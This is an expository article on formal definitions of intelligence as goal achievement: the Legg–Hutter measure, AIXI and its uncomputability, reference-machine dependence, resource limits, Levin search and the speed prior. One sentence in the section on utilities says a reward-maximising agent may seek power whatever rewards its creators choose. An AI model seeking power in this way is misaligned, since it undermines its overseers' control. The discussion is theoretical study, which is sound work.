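# Formal definitions of intelligence as goal achievement under time and resource limits

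## Background: agents, environments, and what a limit can be placed on

Formal definitions of intelligence are mathematical rules that score, or at least rank, any system that pursues a goal, such as a person, a rat or a computer program. Most of them began as informal phrases. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy such phrases. Two from its list of AI researchers disagree about whether intelligence includes making good use of limited resources, a disagreement that recurs throughout the subject. Legg and Hutter's own definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals".

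Suppose two chess programs always play the same moves, one after a second of calculation and the other after a week. They are equally intelligent by the first definition if their games have no time limit, but the faster one is more intelligent by Kurzweil's. Other definitions in the same list also include limits. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon allowed for "some limits of speed and complexity", and Pei Wang defined intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". None of these definitions specifies what a goal is, what an environment is, or which resource is scarce.

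### The agent-environment model

The formal theories mostly represent goals and environments with a model that *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) took from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each interaction cycle, the agent sends the environment an action, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns reward, so winning at chess and finding the way out of a maze are treated as goals in two different environments.

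Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal because the alternatives were too narrow. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that goal. Explaining the goal in words would rule out dogs, cats and most machines. People already use rewards to train animals, and rewards require almost no assumptions about the learner.

Their example is the "Two Coins Game". Two 50-cent coins go up in the air, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. Then the game repeats. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is either 0 or 1 dollar. The chance of winning depends on the guess and on the coins:

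| Guess | Fair coins | Coins that each land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 head | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 heads | 0.25 | 0.64 |

With fair coins, the best play is to guess 1 every time, which earns an average of 50 cents a round, against 33 cents for guessing at random. If both coins have the same bias, the best guess changes to 2 once the chance of heads passes two thirds. Nobody tells the agent about the bias, but an agent that counts heads will eventually notice it and switch, while one that always guesses 1 will keep earning less than it could.

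The history is the full record of observations, rewards and actions so far. A policy, written π, is a function from the history to the next action, or to probabilities for several actions. An environment, written μ, is a probability measure that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history. Legg and Hutter require these probabilities to be computable, meaning that some program can calculate them. The environment can still involve chance, since a very short program can state the odds for a run of fair coin tosses even though no program can predict the results. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier version of the same work, also keeps the sets of actions and percepts finite, so that no agent can take in or send out unlimited information in a single cycle.

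The value of a policy π in an environment μ, V(π, μ), is the expected total reward over all the histories that the two could produce together. This total can be infinite if the interaction never ends. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 cycles. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get.

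The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t cycles ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 at a distance of ten cycles and about 0.004 at a hundred. The agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is then 20 cycles, and the quick agent beats the explorer, with an average discounted reward of 0.90 against 0.21. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 cycles and the explorer wins, 0.94 to 0.90. Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable number in their definition, so they admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The coin game would qualify if it paid half a dollar for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. With fair coins, always guessing 1 then has a value of 0.5, and always guessing 0 has a value of 0.25.

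### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

Testing an agent in a "wide range of environments" gives many values of V, which have to be combined into a single score. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all carry the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity, and they justify this with a test question. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the k-th term is 2k, but with 58 if the k-th term is 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which also fits the first four terms. Most people answer 10, and examiners mark it as correct, because people prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the data.

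Kolmogorov complexity puts a number on simplicity. Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. This is because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits. To extend K to environments, Legg and Hutter put all computable environments into a numbered list and take the complexity of an environment's number. No program can calculate K for every string, so anyone using it in practice has to approximate it.

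K depends on the choice of reference machine, but only up to a constant, because any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translating program. If the translator from U to a second machine is 20 bits long, the shortest description of any string on the second machine is at most 20 bits longer than on U, which hardly matters for long strings.

The choice of reference machine matters more when complexity is used as a weight. Each environment μ gets the weight 2^−K(μ), so every additional bit of description halves its weight. An environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20. The Legg–Hutter measure, universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of an agent's values over all computable environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that such a score leans towards simple environments, because almost all environments have a K above 100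 but those at or below 100 determine nearly the whole score. Almost all environments do have a K above 100, since only finitely many have a K at or below any given value. Whether those few determine nearly the whole score depends on the reference machine, because the environments above 100 each have very little weight but there are infinitely many of them.

The additive constant in K also becomes a multiplicative factor in the weights. A difference of 20 bits between two machines can change the weight of an environment by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that a new reference machine can alter which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference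 machine. Anyone proposing a theory that uses K therefore has to specify the machine, or at least give a reason for preferring some machines to others.

### What "time and resources" can mean

Kurzweil's phrase doesn't specify which resources are limited. In this literature, "time" and "resources" can refer to at least five different quantities, and an agent can use one sparingly while wasting another.

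Interaction cycles measure how much experience an agent needs. A player who detects the biased coins after ten tosses has used fewer cycles than one who needs a thousand. Learning in fewer cycles raises an agent's universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter say that a fast learner could be thought of as "data efficient". But the number of cycles does not measure thinking time. In their model, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so the history is the same whether the player calculates for a second or a century between two tosses.

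Computation steps are the elementary operations of a machine. The machine has to be specified because the agent's program takes steps to choose an action, and a simulation of the environment also takes steps to produce a percept. K counts neither kind of step. Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind illustrates this with chess endgames in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). The rules of the game and of best play determine whether each position with a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. A complete table of these results therefore has a short description and a low K, yet generating it takes an enormous amount of computation. (Levin complexity, a variant of K, also counts running time.) Sunehag therefore uses a fixed reference machine only to compare the lengths of descriptions, and counts work on a separate machine, the system under evaluation.

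Clock time and energy depend on physical hardware, so the same million steps take less time on a faster chip. Clock time and energy enter a definition only when the world keeps changing while the agent computes, as in the model in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian. In this model, time advances in equal instants, the machine carries out a finite number of instructions in each, and an agent that has not finished calculating sends a null action. Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess as an example. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, and it would lose on time.

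Memory is the space an agent has for its program and working data. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so the machine can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. This number is huge but finite, so some program among them must play tournament chess best.

Program length is the number of bits in the agent's code. It limits how much built-in knowledge the agent can have, such as an opening book in chess. It is a different quantity from the K of an environment, although both are measured in bits.

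Outside theory, people rarely count any of these directly. Developers of language models tend to plot performance against money spent or tokens used, where tokens are the pieces of words a model produces one at a time. Sunehag calls these practical proxies, whose relation to the actual work depends on how the system is built.

### One policy, many programs

The values V in the previous pages belong to policies. Resources belong to programs, and many programs can compute the same policy.

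One policy for 20 rounds of the Two Coins Game is to guess whichever number of heads has come up most often so far, and to guess 1 if there is a tie. A short program can follow this rule with three counters. No counter passes 19, so each fits in five bits, and each round takes one addition and a comparison of three numbers.

A second program stores every answer in advance, in a table with one entry for each possible sequence of earlier outcomes. Each toss has three possible outcomes, so the table needs one entry for the first round, three for the second, nine for the third, and 1,743,392,200 for all twenty. At two bits per entry, the table takes up about 436 megabytes. For 100 rounds it would need around 2.6 × 10^47 entries, more than any computer could hold.

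The two programs make the same guess after every history, so they have the same policy and the same value in this game and in any other 20-round game with the same signals. They are also about equally fast. The table is worse only in program length and memory. A third program could make the same guesses without counters by rereading the whole record before each guess. By the end it would have read past outcomes 190 times, while the first program would have processed 19 outcomes once each.

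Someone also had to calculate the table's 1.7 billion answers before the first toss. Sunehag treats building an endgame table and consulting it as separate tasks, each with its own resource use. Whether the resources used to build the table count as the agent's depends on the system boundary, the choice of which parts and which computation count as the system being measured.

The three programs are also equal only if the environment waits for each action. Russell and Subramanian write Agent(l, M) for the function that results when program l runs on machine M, because the function can depend on both. On a slow machine, with tosses arriving every millisecond, the program that rereads its record would start to miss rounds, and its null actions in those rounds would give it a different and worse policy. For this reason they distinguish computable functions from feasible ones. A function is computable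 if some program eventually returns the right output. It is feasible for M if some program running on M returns that output at the right moment, which is true of far fewer functions.

### Five places for a limit

A score of the Legg–Hutter type takes an agent from some set of candidates, places it in each environment, adds up the reward it receives, multiplies the result by the weight of the environment, and sums. A limit on time or resources can enter at each stage of this procedure, or it can come from outside it:

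1. A limit on the horizon restricts how many interaction cycles of reward count towards an agent's value.
2. A limit in the weight of each environment reduces the influence of environments that take a long time to compute.
3. A limit on the set of permitted agents excludes programs that are too long, too slow or too large for a given machine before the comparison begins.
4. A limit in the score itself subtracts a charge for the agent's computation from its reward, or states performance separately for each amount of work.
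5. A limit in the physical world that runs the agent makes slow or wasteful thinking cost reward through its consequences, such as a missed deadline or a flat battery, without any additional term in the formula.

Limiting one part of the setup does not limit the others. If the horizon is 20 cycles, an agent can still compute for any length of time within each cycle. Giving less weight to environments that are slow to compute also places no limit on the agent's computation time.

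## The Legg–Hutter measure, and why it leaves computation out

The Legg–Hutter measure limits the agent's computation at none of these five points. It is a single formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Each part of the formula corresponds to part of Legg and Hutter's informal definition. V(π, μ), the expected total reward, represents the ability to achieve goals. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and the sum over E represents the "wide range" of environments. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The policy π need not be computable and could even be a person pressing buttons. The formula has no term for the agent's program, its memory or the number of steps it takes.

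Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. This ensures that the weights sum to at most 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

### What the weights do to the score

Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Value at K = 3 | Value at K = 5 | Value at K = 10 | Weighted total |
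|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect in the simplest environment only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Fairly good everywhere | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.094 |
| Perfect in the two more complex environments | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.032 |

The agent that can handle only one environment scores higher because that environment is the simplest. The all-round agent would need a value of about 0.8 in every environment to match its score. Perfect play in the most complex environment adds less than 0.001 to an agent's score.

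This complicates Legg and Hutter's argument that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low Υ because it can only play chess. Narrowness is part of the reason, but chess is also complicated to describe, so even perfect chess adds little to Υ. An equally narrow agent that has mastered a game that takes only three bits to describe scores much higher. In the full sum, the other environments can hold up to seven eighths of the weight, so an all-round agent can make up more of the difference than it can here. How much more depends on the reference machine.

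The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an intricately structured environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its K is high, but an agent that does nothing succeeds in it. They weight by complexity because they want to favor agents that apply Occam's razor to their experience, and the razor is a principle for choosing between descriptions of the world, whether or not the details affect reward.

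Applying Occam's razor correctly does not always lead to a better outcome. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player answers "Yes", and the questioner then shoots them. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have survived. The sensible player still does better on average under Υ, because environments without this twist have shorter descriptions and therefore more weight.

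Legg and Hutter also argue that the "No Free Lunch" theorem does not apply to Υ, because the weights are uneven. The theorem, which some critics have taken to rule out any general measure of intelligence, is roughly that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally.

To check that Υ ranks agents sensibly, Legg and Hutter compare four simple ones. The first acts at random. The second keeps a table of which action has yielded the best reward after each observation, follows it 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The third keeps the same kind of table for the last two cycles, so it can learn to do well in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. The fourth also plans two cycles ahead. They conclude that each agent has a higher Υ than the one before. For the third agent this is plausible but not certain, since a larger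 table takes more cycles to fill, and an agent may get more reward with the smaller table when one cycle of memory is enough. The comparison leaves out how much longer the more elaborate agents take to choose an action.

### How the measure treats interaction time

Υ does account for time, measured in interaction cycles. The difficulty was choosing how much weight to give later rewards. Geometric discounting with γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 cycles, but Legg and Hutter object that any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

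Legg and Hutter considered multiplying the reward in cycle i by 1/i² instead, which makes the horizon grow with the agent's age. At cycle 20, about half of the remaining weight falls before cycle 40, and at cycle 1,000, about half falls before cycle 2,000. (With geometric discounting at γ = 0.95, half of the remaining weight always falls within the next 14 cycles.) They liked this because people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. But the rule makes a new agent extremely short-sighted, since the first cycle carries 61% of the total weight.

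In the end, Legg and Hutter let each environment spread its rewards over time in any way, as long as they total at most 1. One of their examples is a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives 0, and sliding down, which happens in the cycle after a climb, gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that always climbs and slides collects 1/3. An agent that considers only the next cycle's reward never chooses to climb, because resting gives more.

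Critics objected that the universe does not limit rewards. Legg and Hutter conceded that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world and assign bounded rewards. They included this system in the environment for convenience.

Because total reward is bounded, agents that learn quickly usually collect more of it. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k and the other gives nothing. An agent that presses the wrong button once and then switches collects 0.5, while one that needs ten wrong presses collects about 0.001. Slow learners can still do well in environments that give rewards late, but specifying a delay of n cycles typically takes about log₂ n bits, so environments with long delays tend to have less weight. Agents that learn from few interactions therefore tend to score higher on Υ, and François Chollet later based his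 measure of intelligence on this kind of efficiency. Υ does not count the time an agent spends computing, so either agent could take a year over each press without reducing its reward.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is the policy that maximises Υ:

AIXI = the π for which Υ(π) is greatest

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI and then constructed an ordering of agents to fit its equations. He and Legg later derived Υ from that ordering, so AIXI unsurprisingly ranks first.

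Υ(π) is an average over many environments and also equals the value of π in one artificial environment, the weighted mixture of all of them. The best policy for that mixture is the one followed by a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it by the rules of probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Jan Leike, states as a proposition that a policy has the greatest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence exactly when it is optimal for the mixture.

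AIXI chooses each action in the following way:

1. It starts with a belief in each environment in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each percept, it multiplies its belief in each environment by the probability which that environment gave to the percept, and rescales.
3. For each available action, it works through all possible future percepts and its own best replies to them, and averages the total reward according to its beliefs.
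4. It takes the action with the highest average.

If AIXI considered only the three environments in the table above, it would start by assigning them probabilities of 79.5%, 19.9% and 0.6%. If it then received a percept that was impossible in the simplest environment and certain in the other two, the probabilities would become 0%, 97% and 3%. AIXI as defined updates probabilities for infinitely many environments.

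The obvious obstacle to computing AIXI's actions is that K is uncomputable, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves more generally that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program to predict each action, gives no reward while AIXI follows the predictions, and gives full reward from the first deviation onwards. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some probability from the start. AIXI also learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour correctly, so it comes to expect almost no reward from continuing to follow the predictions. Eventually this expected reward falls below the probability AIXI assigns to an environment where deviating would give full reward. AIXI would then have to deviate, which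 contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Uncomputability has degrees. Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, meaning a program can print a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when this has happened. Leike and Hutter hold that a model of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to be useful for practical research. AIXI in its original form is not limit computable, for two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly the same value, calculation may never reveal the tie. Second, the original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only from futures in which the interaction never ends, which makes the values harder to calculate.

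Two changes fix both problems and make AIXI limit computable. The agent can ignore ties if it accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and a different definition of value counts the rewards received before an interaction ends. The proof gives no bound on how long the provisional answers take to become good, so it does not make AIXI practical. Hutter tried to get a computable agent with AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

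Leike and Hutter also considered an agent that knows the true environment and only has to plan. If that environment is an ordinary computable probability measure and the discounting is computable, a program can find actions whose value is within any margin ε > 0 of the best. Apart from the problem of exact ties between actions, AIXI is therefore uncomputable because it has to learn in an unlimited class of environments.

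Even so, a computable agent can score almost as well as AIXI. In their work on bad priors, Leike and Hutter note that a look-up table of AIXI's first k actions is enough, if k is large enough for discounting to make later rewards negligible. Suppose there are two possible actions and four possible percepts, and each cycle counts half as much as the one before. A table for 20 cycles then comes within a millionth of AIXI's score. It needs about 3.7 × 10^11 one-bit entries, or 46 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The table exists mathematically, but no general method can fill it in.

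### Reference machines that make AIXI fail

AIXI is the best agent according to Υ only if both use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter's result that any computable policy can come close to the maximum on some machine comes from a construction they call the dogmatic prior. (A prior is a set of initial beliefs, here the weights.)

For any computable policy π, such as one that always does nothing, we can construct an environment that behaves like the usual mixture while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". We can then choose a reference machine that gives this environment ten times as much weight as the usual mixture. An AIXI that uses this machine assigns a probability of about 91% to any deviation leading to hell. It can expect at most about 0.09 from deviating, so it follows π as long as it expects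 more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the two environments predict the same percepts while the agent follows π, so its beliefs never shift between them.

The damage can be severe even in easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior will also get a third right, while random guessing gets half. However, an agent with a horizon of one cycle does succeed at sequence prediction, because a threat about later rewards cannot influence it.

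Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI with a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Υ defined by a different machine. Conversely, a normal AIXI can score close to 0 on a Υ rigged against it, while other agents score close to 1. For agents with a fixed lifetime, they also construct a machine on which the environments scramble the agent's actions so thoroughly that every policy scores the same. They therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

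Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, but it cannot be used to rank policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is, because for any policy there are environments that reward its choices and punish all others.

To reduce the effect of the choice of machine, Legg and Hutter suggested using only simple machines, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols. They reported that the choice among natural machines made little difference to how their simple agents ranked. They also mentioned Markus Müller's attempt to find the simplest universal machines mathematically. Leike and Hutter later explained that the attempt failed because the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

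Requiring short translators between machines does not exclude the dogmatic machine either. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 bits to imitate the normal one. The translator in the other direction is also short if π is as simple as doing nothing. A few bits are enough to change a ranking. If a second machine gave the first environment in the table above 5 bits and the second one 3, the score of the agent that is perfect only in the first would fall from 0.125 to 0.031, moving it from first place to last. The all-round agent would stay at 0.094, and the agent that is perfect in the other two would lead with 0.126. Leike and Hutter consider their bad machines unnatural but have no general definition of a natural one.

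AIXI stays attached to its initial beliefs because it explores too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. This is false for some priors, but adding exploration can help. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter's exploring agent, BayesExp, comes close to optimal performance on average over time whatever the reference machine, but it has to take actions that are very likely to be harmful or dangerous according to its own beliefs. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the score Υ still depends on the reference machine.

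### From rewards to utilities

In a newer version of the theory, AIXI maximises a utility function instead of a reward signal (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of actions and percepts. The sum of rewards is one such function, and others could depend on what the agent observes. One motive for the change is safety, because an agent that maximises a reward signal may seek power, whatever rewards its creators choose.

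Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent receives utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and 0 if it never presses it. Pressing one cycle later is always better, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require utility functions to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. Under this condition, an optimal policy always exists.

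Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide what to do about programs that stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can remove all such programs from AIXI's list of hypotheses. The end of percepts is usually interpreted as the agent's death. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, while a risky one either gives a reward of 2 or ends the interaction, with equal probability. If the reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t), always playing safe has a value of 1, and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. They propose instead that the agent is ignorant of what comes next and should assume the worst. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same values as death, since the worst that can follow is zero reward forever.

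The extension broadens what counts as a goal, but the measure still leaves out computation. The history records what the agent did and perceived, but not how long it computed. A utility function therefore could not reward the agent for computing less unless the environment reported the agent's computation as part of a percept.

### The argument that limits are "superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter left computation out deliberately. After quoting definitions by Kurzweil, by Newell and Simon, by Wang and by David Poole and his co-authors, they wrote that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, which they think likely, then every possible agent already has them, and mentioning them in the definition adds nothing. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation,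 and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they no longer had to use computation sparingly.

Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter made a similar objection to a test by W. D. Smith, which included only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They argued that if a breakthrough let machines solve some harder problems, those machines would surely be more intelligent.

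The argument works well against Newell and Simon. Their definition mentions limits of speed and complexity as conditions under which real systems behave appropriately, but real systems would have those limits even if the definition didn't mention them. Legg and Hutter suggest that Kurzweil's definition may be superfluous in the same way, but his is harder to dismiss because it changes the ranking. If two chess programs always play the same moves, his definition ranks the faster one higher.

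Legg and Hutter say that two such programs differ in efficiency of intelligence, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, and they describe this efficiency as a key goal of AI research. They keep it separate from intelligence itself, whereas other theories make it part of the score. So far, the dispute is largely about which of the two quantities should be called intelligence.

The rat example makes a good case that savings in size and energy, such as a smaller brain, don't add to intelligence. It doesn't show the same for speed, because readers naturally imagine a rat that thinks about as fast as a person. If the rat needed a year to work out each answer, few people would say it had human-level abilities. Speed, unlike brain size, seems to be part of what people mean by ability.

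Pei Wang takes the opposite position to Legg and Hutter. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) argues that a working definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research, and be as simple as possible. He defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A computer that plays tic-tac-toe from a complete table has limited resources, but they are sufficient for the game, so its play would not count as intelligent. AIXI, which scores highest on Υ, would not count either, because it has all the computation it needs.

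Wang defends his definition by its results, including the many cognitive phenomena he says it explains. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, William Rapaport (2020) questions whether it does what Wang intended, arguing that it is a theory of intelligence, artificial or not, and doesn't mark out AI as a field of research. Wang's definition also provides no scale, so it leaves open how to compare two systems that both adapt, whereas Υ at least defines what it would mean for one agent to be more intelligent than another.

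Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* takes Legg and Hutter as representatives of the view that intelligence means optimisation. It also discusses the common defence that a theory can leave some limits out because science often solves an idealised problem first and adds the complications later. Wang accepts that this is often proper, but not when the supposedly separate problems are aspects of a single one. By that standard, Υ can leave computation out only if computation could be added later without changing what Υ measures.

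### What the argument settles, and what it does not

Legg and Hutter are right to leave computation out when ranking physical agents by what they achieve. A warehouse robot that has a slow processor and must stop to calculate at every corner delivers fewer parcels in a shift than a faster robot. Its lower total already reflects its slowness, so a separate penalty for slow thinking would count that slowness twice.

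Unlike this warehouse, the environments in the formula for Υ do not change while the agent computes. A robot that spends a century at every corner delivers as many parcels as one that spends a millisecond, so the two have the same Υ. This turn-taking removes the only way slowness could lower an agent's reward, though Legg and Hutter say it is not a serious restriction. Their argument that limits are superfluous depends on slowness lowering reward.

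The same gap appears in their remarks on learning. They say that trying a vast number of solutions until one works might not take much intelligence, and that intelligence is more a matter of learning as quickly as the problem allows. Υ applies this standard to trials in the environment, each of which uses a cycle. An agent that simulates the same trials within its own program uses no cycles and loses no reward. AIXI is the extreme case, because it works through every possible future before each action.

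Legg and Hutter openly accept part of this. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in an enormous table. They reply that they do not care whether an agent is clever or "absurdly inefficient", as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This position is consistent for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, but less helpful to someone who has to build the machine and choose between two algorithms.

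Suppose that algorithm A needs a million steps for each action and would earn 0.6 in some environment, while algorithm B needs a trillion steps and would earn 0.7. If other environments give similar results, Υ ranks B higher because it depends only on the policies. But if the world runs in real time, as in Russell and Subramanian's model, and the computer manages a billion steps per cycle, A wins because B misses nearly every deadline. On a computer ten thousand times faster, B wins again. Observing the physical machines does not separate the algorithms from the hardware either. If B runs on the faster computer and A on the slower one, B will earn more, but this does not show which would do better on the same machine.

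Adding real time to Υ would therefore require scoring a program together with the machine that runs it, instead of a policy. This supports Wang's doubt about adding the limits later, at least for time, but not his further claim that resources have to be insufficient, since A and B can be compared on a computer fast enough for both.

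## Weighting environments by how long they take to compute

The simplest way to bring computation into Υ is to change the weights, so that environments that are slow to compute count for less. The usual replacement for K is Levin complexity, written Kt and named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

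The number of computation steps that p takes on the reference machine is time(p). The weight 2^(−Kt) is 2^(−length(p)) divided by time(p), for the program p with the lowest total length(p) + log₂ time(p). Adding one bit to the program halves the weight, and so does doubling the running time.

Suppose the best program for environment A is 100 bits long and produces its percepts in 2^10 steps, while the best program for B is 60 bits long and takes 2^60 steps. At a billion steps per second, A takes about a microsecond and B about 37 years. Under K, B gets 2^40 (about a trillion) times as much weight as A. Kt is 110 for A and 120 for B, so under Kt, A gets 2^10 times as much weight as B.

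This result depends on the reference machine even more than K does. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to K, but it can multiply the logarithm of the running time. If another machine needed only the square root of the number of steps, with programs of the same length, Kt would be 105 for A and 90 for B, so B would again have the lower value.

### Levin search

There are many ways to combine length and time in one number. Kt uses this sum because it comes from Levin search, a general method for solving problems whose solutions are easy to check.

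*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces Levin search with an example of two algorithms that solve the same problem, where nobody knows which is faster. A computer can run both in parallel, each at half speed, and stop when one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone. Levin search does the same with all possible programs. Because there are infinitely many, they cannot all get equal shares of the computer's time, so each program p gets a fraction 2^(−length(p)).

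An ordinary computer can carry out the search in phases, starting with i = 1:

1. In phase i, it takes every program of at most i bits.
2. It runs each program p from the beginning for 2^(i − length(p)) steps.
3. It checks every output and stops if one of them solves the problem.
4. Otherwise it moves on to phase i + 1, which doubles each program's time.

In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 7-bit program gets 8 and a 10-bit program gets 1. A program of length l that needs t steps finishes in the first phase i where 2^(i − l) ≥ t, or i ≥ l + log₂ t. Kt minimises this sum, so Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the phase in which x first appears. The program for A finishes in phase 110 and the program for B in phase 120, after about a thousand times as much work.

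The phases also show why Kt is computable and K is not. We can find Kt(x) by running the phases until x appears, which must happen eventually because some program stores x and prints it. Any program that would finish only in a later phase has a higher total. This doesn't work for K, because a shorter program might still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever print x.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* explains that restarting every program in each phase wastes little time, because about half of the total time still goes to the last phase. If the best program for a problem has length l, Levin search takes at most about 2^(l+1) times as long as that program. This factor is the same for small and large instances of the problem, so in this sense no program is faster than Levin search by more than a constant factor. But *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined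 Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited use in practice to this constant, which is 2,048 for a 10-bit program and about 2.5 × 10^30 for a 100-bit program. If the 100-bit program takes a microsecond, the search could take 8 × 10^16 years.

Levin search also needs a fast way to check answers. Checking is harder when a task involves chance, because a bad policy may succeed once by luck. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) includes a version of the search for such tasks.

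### The speed prior

In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same division of time to assign probabilities to data. The standard choice was Solomonoff's prior, which gives each sequence the probability that a universal machine prints it when coin tosses supply the program. Schmidhuber objected that this prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

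Schmidhuber's alternative, which he derived in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starts from FAST, a version of Levin search that runs all programs in phases and writes down everything they print without checking it. He postulates that the total probability of all strings that FAST cannot produce within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it should get half as much probability.

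A procedure for sampling from the resulting speed prior tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the procedure allows 2^i steps of computation. It then runs a program whose bits come from further tosses, and halves the remaining time whenever the program reads another bit. The speed prior of a string is the probability that the output begins with that string.

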